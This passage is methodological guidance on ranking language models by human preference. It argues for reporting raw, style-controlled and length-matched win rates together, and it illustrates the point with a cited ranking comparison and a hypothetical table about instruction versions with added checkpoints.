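For a ranking of many models on ordinary requests, the evaluator should publish the raw and controlled results together, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. Matching every answer would take a lot of work, and a large gap between the two rankings shows which models' positions depend on style. In Huang and colleagues' first round, NVIDIA's model led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 in the raw ratings, and by 1,095 to 1,094 in the controlled ones. Someone who saw only the controlled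 ratings wouldn't know that people had preferred NVIDIA's answers as written.

Raw and matched results are more useful than the controlled estimate when you test a deliberate change to one set of instructions, such as adding checkpoints. The new version will nearly always be longer, so the controlled estimate is based on few comparisons at equal length.

All three are worth having when the controlled result reverses the raw one and a decision depends on the answer. Suppose an evaluator tests B-type and D-type versions against A-type versions on many tasks, and gets these win rates:

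| Version tested | Raw, against A | Controlled, against A | Against A with unneeded text added to match the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 47.5% | 50% |
| D | 60% | 47.5% | 60% |

B and D have the same results in the first two columns, and an evaluator who trusted the controlled rate would reject both. In the last column, B does no better than other unneeded text of the same length, while D keeps its whole lead, which suggests that the judges were responding to the checkpoints.

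The evaluator should choose the features to control for before seeing the results, as researchers do with the main outcome measure in a trial. The report should also give the average length of each version and the number of comparisons in which the two answers were about equally long. If only a handful of comparisons were that close in length, the controlled figure is mostly a guess.
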